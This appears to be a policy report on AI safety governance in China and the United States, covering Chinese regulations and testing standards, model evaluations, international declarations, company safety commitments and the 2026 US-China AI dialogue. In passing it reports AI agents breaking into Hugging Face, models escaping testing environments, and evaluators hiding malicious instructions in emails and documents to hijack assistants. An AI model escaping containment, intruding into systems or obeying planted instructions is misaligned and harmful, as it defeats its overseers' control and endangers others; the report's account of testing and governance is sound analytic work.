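Scarcity has made Chinese laboratories good at economising. In written testimony to Congress, Chan described how they use distillation and store a model's parameters at lower precision so that it runs on less hardware. The Decoder reported that the White House's science adviser has accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) defends distillation as a widely accepted technique in the industry. Whether or not it is legal, distillation matters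 for safety because it lets a developer copy some of what a model can do without copying the filters and account checks that its owner runs around it.

A shortage of chips also gives developers a reason to publish weights, because users then run the models on their own hardware. Chinese models accounted for about 41 percent of open-model downloads worldwide over the previous year, according to a Hugging Face report that Huxiu cited in June. They also lead open models in quality. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release. Kimi K3 beat it at hacking a month later, and by October GLM-5.3 had taken the lead.

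These models are cheap for attackers to use. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Defenders benefit too. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) notes that an open model from Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face.

Many companies contribute to this lead. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. A promise from DeepSeek would therefore achieve little unless the Chinese government bound the other developers too.

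### What Chinese law requires

The Chinese government has been binding AI companies for years, mostly through the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet. These are the main national rules:

| Rule | In force since | What it requires | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Companies register algorithms that could sway public opinion | Public opinion, treatment of users and workers |
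| Provisions on "deep synthesis" | January 2023 | Providers label synthetic media and check users' identities | Deepfakes, fraud, rumours |
| Interim Measures on generative AI services | August 2023 | Providers pass a security assessment and register before launching services that could sway opinion | Political content, personal data, discrimination |
| Measures on labelling AI content | September 2025 | Providers add visible labels and hidden ones in the file's data, and platforms check for them | Deception |
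| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | The state improves AI ethics rules, risk monitoring and supervision | General policy, network security |

The security assessment works much like a licence for chatbots. A company tests its model, or hires someone to test it, and submits the results to the regulator. A 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, specifies the tests. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. Assessors put at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample of permitted ones, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

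The 31 risks start with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. Others include discrimination, violations of business secrets and personal rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. Under the standard, companies should also watch for AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and for people misusing AI to make malware or biological or chemical weapons. But the standard sets no pass mark for any of these dangers, so a model could meet every numerical requirement and still be very good at hacking hospital computer systems.

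The Interim Measures also exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. They would therefore not cover a prototype that escapes during an internal test, much as California's law did not cover OpenAI's prototype. Nor would they cover a model that a foreign criminal downloads and runs at home.

Some other rules come closer to frontier dangers. Trial measures on research ethics, in force since December 2023, require institutions to get an expert review of certain highly autonomous systems that could endanger people's safety or health, and this requirement can apply before any public release. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, and these could include a damaging break-in by an AI agent. In September 2025 a government standards committee published version 2.0 of its AI Safety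 Governance Framework, which discusses loss of control and help with weapons in some detail. But the framework is guidance, so companies can't be fined for ignoring it.

Rules on content and social control can still improve safety somewhat. A company that has to filter political answers already has the staff and software to filter questions about nerve agents. Identity checks make it riskier to misuse a model through its developer's website. These benefits disappear once someone runs the open weights on private hardware.

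Chinese leaders seem to think the present rules are not enough. In July 2026, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. Xiao, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University, writes that both the United States and China still have to build significant government capacity, because most of the expertise is in companies and universities.

### Commitments, institutes and published tests

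In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and Z.ai (then called Zhipu), signed voluntary AI Safety Commitments organised by a government-backed industry alliance. They promised to maintain safety teams, test their models with simulated attacks, protect their data and infrastructure, be more open about risks and support safety research. The commitments resemble those of Western companies, but they don't include a promise to define a level of risk at which the signatories would stop.

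The China AI Safety and Development Association, set up in February 2025, is China's nearest counterpart to the British and American institutes. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. So far it has mainly represented China in discussions abroad. It has no power to demand a model for testing or to delay a release.

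Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, has done the most detailed public safety work. It published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework sets two thresholds for each danger. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and one that crosses a "red line" should not be deployed or developed further until its makers have reduced the risk.

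The laboratory then tested Chinese and American models against these lines in seven areas. No model crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research, but most crossed it for persuasion and manipulation. The testers could not rule out that most models had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical dangers. These results are from mid-2025, and the findings on hacking are certainly out of date. Still, the tests show that a Chinese institution can look for the same dangers that worry American companies and publish what it finds. Singer adds that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the results of the laboratory's extreme-risk tests similar to his company's.

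But Shanghai AI Lab doesn't build China's leading commercial models. Its framework matters only if companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai adopt it or the government makes them.

### How the developers compare

Chinese developers publish less about dangerous abilities. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, it reported coding results but none for hacking, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, so CAISI had to measure these itself. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, even when testers used published jailbreaks. But it never refused to help on ten tasks that involved building working attacks without a stated criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though it refused them more often than other Chinese models did.

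GLM-5.2 did well on one measure, resistance to hijacking. CAISI hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to test whether they could hijack a model working as an assistant. None of the 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. Attacks that CAISI's software adapted to each model did eventually succeed against it, sooner than against the American models but later than against other open models.

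To compare safeguards, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may use on its website, but tested the American models with their developers' filters switched on. The result is a fair guide to what a criminal can get from downloaded weights, though criminals can also train the model to stop refusing requests. It is a poor guide to how carefully Z.ai runs its own service.

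Z.ai took more care with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of further testing. It also limited the most sensitive functions to selected partners and verified users, KrASIA reported. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which continue to require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Z.ai's restrictions could work only until it published the weights, and two weeks gives hospitals and banks very little time to install patches. Still, the company accepted that dangerous abilities were a reason to delay a release.

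Safety practices can differ as much between companies in the same country as between countries. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded eight developers on their safety practices. Among the American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI and Meta got a D. The Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek also got a D, and Alibaba got a D−. The index relies heavily on what companies disclose, so it may underrate firms that do safety work without publishing it.

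Accidents are even harder to compare, because they often become public only when a developer discloses them. Representative Ro Khanna wrote to the Commerce Department in August that Kimi K3, too, had escaped a testing environment, and complained that CAISI had stopped publishing some of its results on how Chinese models handle propaganda (Khanna, 2026). If CAISI publishes less about Chinese models, outsiders will find it harder to judge how safe those models are.

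### How much of the premise survives

China's Cyberspace Administration clearly can enforce AI rules when it wants to. In June 2025 it said that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a campaign against misuse, including unregistered services and apps for making fake nude images. But there is no similar public record of it stopping a model because the model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, so critics who call Chinese enforcement weak are partly right. They also say that hardly anyone outside the companies tests for catastrophic risks, and that the rules don't cover the state or the army.

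The complaint about testing is stronger. Much of the detailed public evidence about what malicious users could do with Chinese models comes from the British and American governments, which usually see a model only around its release. Chinese regulators may run tests without publishing them, but a foreign government can't base policy on tests it knows nothing about.

China's rules exempt the state and the military, and the EU's AI Act has a similar exemption. China's matters more if private companies there are less separate from the state, as many American officials believe.

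Defenders of China's record can point out that its rules for generative AI took effect more than two years before California's SB 53, and that Congress has still passed nothing comparable. Unlike an American company, a Chinese company needs approval to offer a chatbot to the public.

So China does have AI rules, though it is mostly true that few binding ones cover frontier dangers. If an American company stops its model from helping with hacking, criminals may have to wait only four to seven months for an open Chinese model of similar ability. For accidents with the newest and most capable systems, Chinese laboratories are probably a smaller source of danger than American ones for now, because they are behind and have fewer chips. Chinese developers lack strict rules for dangerous internal tests, but the United States has few binding ones for China to match.

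## International AI principles so far: who signed and what followed

The United States and China have both signed international statements calling for safe AI, but neither has signed one that obliges it to test a model, report an accident or hold back a release. The table lists the main multilateral texts and bodies by date. "Joined" means the government endorsed the text, either by signing it or as part of a consensus.

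| Date | Text or body | Content | Binding? | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | OECD AI Principles | Five values, including safety and accountability, and advice to governments | No | Joined | Not an OECD member |
| June 2019 | G20 AI Principles | Principles drawn from the OECD's | No | Joined | Joined |
| Nov. 2021 | UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | Human rights, oversight, opposition to mass surveillance | No | Not a member then | Joined |
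| Feb. 2023 | Call to action on military AI, The Hague | Responsible military use | No | Joined | Joined |
| Oct. 2023 | G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | Eleven actions for developers of advanced AI | No | Joined | Not a G7 member |
| Nov. 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Frontier risks, shared research | No | Joined | Joined |
| Nov. 2023 | Political Declaration on military AI | Legal review, testing, human responsibility | No | Led | Stayed out |
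| March 2024 | UN resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safeguards and development | No | Led | Joined |
| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration and two related statements | Risk thresholds, safety institutes | No | Joined | Stayed out |
| July 2024 | UN resolution on AI capacity-building | Help for developing countries | No | Joined | Led |
| Sept. 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI | Human rights, democracy, rule of law | Yes, for states that ratify | Signed, not ratified | Stayed out |
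| Sept. 2024 | Blueprint for Action on military AI, Seoul | Human control, including over nuclear weapons | No | Joined | Stayed out |
| Sept. 2024 | UN Global Digital Compact | Cooperation on AI and other digital matters | No | Joined | Joined |
| Feb. 2025 | Paris summit statement | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | No | Refused | Joined |
| Aug. 2025 | UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Reports and discussion | No | Accepted their creation, later opposed the panel | Joined |
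| Feb. 2026 | Declaration on military AI, A Coruña | Practical steps toward responsible use | No | Refused | Refused |
| Feb. 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Access to AI and its economic benefits | No | Joined | Joined |

The only treaty on the list has no Chinese signature and no American ratification.

### The early principles

In May 2019 the members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, and six other countries adopted the first intergovernmental principles on AI. Under these principles, AI should benefit people, respect human rights, be transparent, stay secure and safe throughout its life, and have someone accountable for it. China signed on to them a month later through the G20. A 2024 OECD revision, to which China is not a party, added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that threatens undue harm.

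All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency, adopted a much longer recommendation in 2021. It opposes using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring. China accepted this wording but kept running one of the world's largest surveillance systems. The United States was not a member at the time. It left UNESCO in 2018, rejoined in 2023, and gave notice in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

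Under the G7's Hiroshima code of October 2023, companies that build advanced models should test them before and after release, publish what they can and can't do, share information about incidents and protect the weights. At the Paris summit, the OECD launched a system through which companies can voluntarily report how they follow the code. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), the OECD was working on a second version of the system a year later. China does not take part in this process.

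### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The 28 countries attending and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) mentions cybersecurity, biotechnology and the problem of controlling AI. China's signature was the main diplomatic achievement, but the signatories promised only to study the risks together and build their own policies, "collaborating as appropriate".

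The Seoul summit in May 2024 came closest to agreement on limits. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both. The ministers said a model could pose severe risks if it were able to help non-state groups get chemical or biological weapons, or to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself. They planned to set the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris.

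China signed none of the Seoul texts. The leaders' declaration came from a small group of American partners and included a pledge to promote "democratic values", which may have made it unattractive to Beijing. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that China did not rule out taking part later.

The statement from the Paris summit in February 2025 contained no thresholds and turned to other subjects. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that the 58 countries that backed it called for open and ethical AI, wider access and less market concentration, and set up an observatory to track AI's energy use. A note at the head of the text, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), limits the statement to civilian uses.

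The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement, apparently for nearly opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. Vice President JD Vance warned in his Paris speech against excessive regulation and "hand-wringing about safety". The Trump administration, then three weeks old, had already revoked its predecessor's main order on AI safety. It would have been odd for it to sign a statement calling for stronger international governance, even though the statement contained little about safety.

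A year later, the United States did sign the declaration in New Delhi. The version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and a UN development fund as endorsers. The short text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk", whereas the Bletchley Declaration had mentioned risk more than a dozen times. Brookings suggests that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies, and nothing in the New Delhi declaration conflicts with that position.

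Between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, the number of signatories roughly tripled and the declarations lost nearly all their safety content. The growth in membership was part of the reason, but each host also chose its own theme, the American government changed, and many countries worried more about being shut out of AI than about being harmed by it.

### The United Nations

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. Both passed without a vote, and each country co-sponsored the other's text. Most UN members want both safeguards and help with AI, which gave the two countries some reason to support each other's resolutions. Both resolutions leave out military AI and, like nearly all Assembly resolutions, are only recommendations.

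The UN has since built two small institutions: a scientific panel that assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others to discuss it. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) traces them from an advisory body that met in 2023 to the Global Digital Compact, which all 193 member states adopted in 2024, and a General Assembly decision of August 2025.

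The panel published a preliminary report on July 1, 2026. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said there was no scientific guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) adds that the panel described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act on but may act too late if they wait until it is clear.

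The Dialogue met in Geneva a few days later. It ended with an 18-page summary by its two chairs, and governments made no commitments. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that giving every country equal standing is the forum's strength but also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum every country will accept. Protecting children was one of the clearest areas of agreement. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that governments ranked capacity-building first in the consultations, while nearly every other group ranked safety first. The Dialogue's next session, in New York in May 2027, is the last under its present mandate.

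The United States let the August 2025 resolution pass, but in February 2026 it voted against appointing the panel's 40 members. Only Paraguay joined it, and 117 countries voted in favour. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, explained the American position in New Delhi that month. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, according to the text of Kratsios (2026), *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He made several arguments:

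- Countries have different needs, so they should govern AI locally.
- A focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy.
- Central control in the name of safety makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny.
- International efforts are either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination.

The point about established companies has some merit, because large firms can afford to comply with complicated rules more easily than small ones. But the UN bodies cannot control anyone. The panel writes reports, and the Dialogue produces summaries. Kratsios could reply that weak bodies sometimes grow stronger, though these two would need many more votes to do so.

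His last argument would count against any international agreement, because it treats those that don't limit national choices as symbolic and those that do as a sacrifice. It would also rule out every arms control treaty the United States has signed. The administration doesn't seem to apply it consistently, since it opened talks with Beijing on AI dangers later the same year. The administration objects more to multilateral bodies than to cooperation itself.

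The United States and China have also started their own groups. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI at a meeting of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to found China's World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Experts at a Brookings meeting that month noted that the organization had no Western members and few African ones, and described it as more for optics than a source of clear commitments. They also questioned what Pax Silica had to offer without a public framework. Neither group has adopted limits on dangerous AI.

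### A treaty, and the military declarations

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The Biden administration signed the same day, along with Britain, the EU and others. Governments that ratify it must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their lifecycle.

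The treaty doesn't cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. They can also choose whether to apply its duties directly to private companies or address companies' risks in some other way, a flexibility the United States wanted during the negotiations. So even if the United States ratified the treaty, OpenAI and Anthropic would not necessarily have to do anything new.

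Military AI has its own series of declarations. In February 2023, the United States and China supported a general call to action at a conference in The Hague. China then did not join the American-led Political Declaration, which more than 50 states have endorsed. In September 2024, it also declined to endorse a blueprint negotiated in Seoul that called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Xi Jinping accepted nearly the same principle in a statement with President Joe Biden two months later, so the wording can't have been the main obstacle. China may prefer to settle such questions directly with the United States.

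At the next conference, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China both refused. The Dutch defence minister called the problem a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits on military AI but don't want to restrict themselves while their rivals remain unrestricted.

### Whether companies kept the Seoul commitments

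At the Seoul summit, companies also made the most specific promises so far. Sixteen signed at first, and four joined later. Three of the 20 (Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI) were Chinese. According to a UK government press release, the companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, to define risks that would be "intolerable" without safeguards, and in extreme cases to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

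Twelve signatories published frameworks. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, shows that six others published nothing, while IBM and Samsung published something narrower. Soon after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, concluded that most of the original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to do at least part of what they promised. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) still counted eight companies without a framework, including all three from China.

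Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before the summit. Of the 17 companies that still had to write one, nine did. This is a modest success for a promise with no penalty for breaking it, although some of the nine might have written a framework anyway to satisfy customers or prepare for new laws.

The frameworks are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. A framework that combined the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their peers.

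No company scored above 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most used terms like "severe" without a way to measure them. In their frameworks, companies often promise only that they "may consider" major decisions such as a pause. Some had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. Several also measured risk relative to what competitors' models could already do, which would let every company lower its standards as soon as one did.

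Anthropic had promised since 2023 not to train a more dangerous model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It dropped this promise in February 2026, partly because its competitors had made no such promise and were pressing ahead.

The White House had collected similar voluntary promises in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI had the highest at 83 percent. On the promise to secure model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Their security may be better than these scores suggest, because companies have good reasons not to publish the details. But a rival has no reason to rely on a company's promise if outsiders can't see whether the company has kept it.

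These studies measured documents and disclosures, so none of them could test the most important promise, to hold back a profitable model if it is too dangerous.

### The safety institutes and the scientific report

At Seoul, leaders also agreed to connect their governments' AI safety institutes. The UK government said the network would share information about models and their risks and track incidents. Its ten members, which included the United States, Britain, the EU and Japan but not China, first met in San Francisco that November.

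The members have since run joint tests to find out why different laboratories get different results from the same model, for example when they test it in several languages. This is useful because countries can't agree on a danger if they measure it differently. But the network has no power to obtain a model, and it has not become a system for warning members of incidents. Britain and the United States cooperate most closely. They had already agreed to work together before the Seoul summit, and their institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 in 2026.

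Politics has changed the network's language more than its work. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and the network dropped "safety" from its name at the end of that year. But Brookings found the American centre still active in the network in March 2026.

The International AI Safety Report began at Bletchley. It summarises the scientific evidence on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Bengio leads the large group of researchers who write it, and experts nominated by about 30 governments and international organisations advise them. The second full edition appeared shortly before the New Delhi summit. It covers practical measures such as tests for dangerous abilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches a certain ability. China backed this edition, but the United States,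 which had supported the first, did not.

Bengio now also co-chairs the UN panel, so the two reports overlap. The UN report has the support of a universal body but is more exposed to politics. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former negotiator for developing countries, argues that to survive, such panels must take account of political realities, or governments will ignore their science, without letting politicians influence the science, or nobody will trust it.

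### What a signature is worth

Supporters of these texts usually argue that they give governments a common vocabulary and the habit of meeting. There is decent evidence for the common vocabulary. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe treaty both use a definition of an AI system that closely follows the OECD's. At the Brookings meeting, participants noted that Chinese AI law had come to include the International AI Safety Report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk.

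Some voluntary promises have also become legal duties. California's SB 53 requires safety frameworks like those promised at Seoul, and the EU's code of practice asks for them too. Stelling and colleagues warn that these documents are so vague that it is unclear what would violate them. Still, the laws were easier to write because companies had already conceded the principle. This is probably the summits' most important practical effect, and it came through domestic law.

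Critics reply that broad wording lets governments sign without giving anything up. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, called for a move from symbolic gestures to enforceable commitments, but every summit since has moved in the opposite direction. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the New Delhi text. Fortune (2026) judged the week there strong on investment but weaker on binding commitments.

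Shared wording can also hide disagreement. The American and Chinese governments can both sign a call for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" because each decides for itself what the words mean. When Chinese regulators test whether a model is safe, they check whether it produces forbidden political content. American officials would call that censorship, and in New Delhi, Kratsios promised partners AI "without embedded political orthodoxies".

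Signing must have some consequences, or no government would refuse. The United States declined to sign at Paris, China declined at Seoul, and both declined at A Coruña, although none of those texts could have forced them to do anything. Governments evidently expect others to cite the texts they sign against them. A signature is therefore some evidence, mostly of what a government is willing to be associated with at the time. It is a poor guide to what the next government will do: the United States signed at Seoul, then declined at Paris after a change of administration.

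A declaration of principles leaves every payoff in the two-country game described earlier the same, so it can't solve a prisoner's dilemma. It could help if each country would restrain itself when it expected the other to do so. In that case, a shared scientific report may do more, because it can change how dangerous each government thinks the race is. But the Chinese and American governments would both have to believe it, and the US government has now distanced itself from both of the main reports.

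### Why limits are harder to agree on

Limits on AI affect the United States and China differently. A cap on the largest training runs would mainly restrict American companies, which have the most chips, while a ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models would mainly restrict Chinese companies, which lead in open models. Each government could propose a limit that suits it and that the other has reason to refuse, whereas a call for trustworthy AI requires almost nothing of either.

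A limit also needs a number or a test, which is difficult to set. The ministers at Seoul named the dangerous abilities but never produced the thresholds. Even without a treaty at stake, people disagree over how far DeepSeek's V4 trails American models. If a limit depended on such a measurement, both sides would have a much stronger reason to dispute it. Each would also want a way to check that the other was complying, which no declaration so far provides.

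Governments can't easily promise other countries something that their own laws don't require. An American president could sign a declaration in favour of testing, but a lasting promise that every company will submit to tests would need legislation. China could probably bind its companies faster. It is more likely to have difficulty binding the state and the military, which its AI rules and most of the international texts don't cover.

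The membership of these forums makes limits on frontier models less likely. Most of the 90 countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration have no frontier developer. Limits would mainly bind other countries, while access to AI is an immediate problem for them, so they reasonably use their influence to seek access. An agreement on limits needs far fewer signatures, but they must include those of the United States and China.

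Some governments still want a wider agreement. Britain plans to make AI central to its 2027 G20 presidency and to seek shared principles and standards, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, suggested in November that countries could start with ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents, but he named no one to organise the work. The participants at the Brookings meeting doubted that the UN would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to incidents caused by open-weight models.

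## How Washington and Beijing frame AI safety in their talks

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up an incident channel for warning each other of a serious AI event. Larger forums have not produced such specific cooperation. But neither government promised to limit anything, and they see the purpose of the talks so differently that their official texts use different names for the technology.

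### The official talks since 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Their officials met only once, in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI and had said beforehand that US technology restrictions were not up for negotiation. The Chinese delegation protested against those restrictions and said that the United Nations should be the main place for governing AI. The same day, Biden raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars, computer chips and other goods.

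The meeting ended without a joint statement or a date for another. The two sides had come to discuss different things, and American officials reportedly complained that China had sent diplomats with little technical knowledge. The US presidential election was also less than six months away, so neither side had much reason to put effort into a process that the next president might drop.

Biden and Xi made more progress on a narrower subject in Lima in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the agreement in their accounts of the meeting. It required little change from either country, since neither is known to have planned to let a machine order a nuclear strike. It also left open how far AI may shape the advice a president receives in the minutes before such a decision. Still, it is the only specific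 limit on AI that the two countries have accepted together.

Donald Trump took office two months later, and the two governments held no official AI talks for most of the next two years. Xi named AI as a possible area of cooperation when he and Trump met in South Korea in October 2025, but nothing came of it at the time. Xiao, the Tsinghua University expert, called the gap remarkable, given how fast AI was advancing and how many incidents there had been.

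The talks restarted with Trump's visit to Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry announced a few days later that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue between their governments. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists a series of American moves against China around the same time, including a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. In an article published later that month, Fudan University (2026) said the summit had put AI into a more pragmatic framework and called the long-term prospects promising. The American specialists and other contributors to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford, were less sure what the new channels would achieve.

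It took four months to hold the first session. At the start of September, Chen's *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) reported plans for the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI. The two sides instead discussed AI during a round of trade talks in New York on September 20. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) names the main participants as Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

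Putting AI into the trade talks places it with senior officials, Bessent and He, who already meet regularly. But neither is an expert on AI safety, and tariff disputes could disrupt the AI talks. At the Washington summit that followed, the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports.

During Xi's state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, the two governments formally agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel. The next exchange was due in November.

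On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke about AI to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a New York organisation that promotes ties between the countries. He said the two countries would keep competing but had to work together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not promise to slow AI development. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Our interests will not always coincide."

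Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. On November 19, Trump told the leaders there that AI's risks needed careful management but that Washington would resist measures that stifled the technology, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to address AI security risks together. By the next day, Trump was saying that he and Xi wanted to work together on AI safety rules, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026).

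It is unclear whether the November round took place. The talks were still due on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. Officials may also have met quietly. But by early December, neither government seems to have announced a separate session or published results from one. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida.

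### Two versions of the September agreement

The two governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed. The American version is The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Xi's visit. The Chinese version is China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), where AI comes seventh, just before the loan of two giant pandas to the Atlanta zoo. The passages on AI are nearly identical:

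| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
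| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The wording of both texts was evidently negotiated. They present benefits alongside risks, which suits the Chinese government, which wants access to technology, and the American government, which dislikes talk of doom. Neither text mentions testing, limits or slower development.

The obvious difference is the name each side uses for AI. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese text doesn't use the term. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson politely declined to adopt it, saying only that China "respects their choice of the term" (Xinhua, 2026, *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence*).

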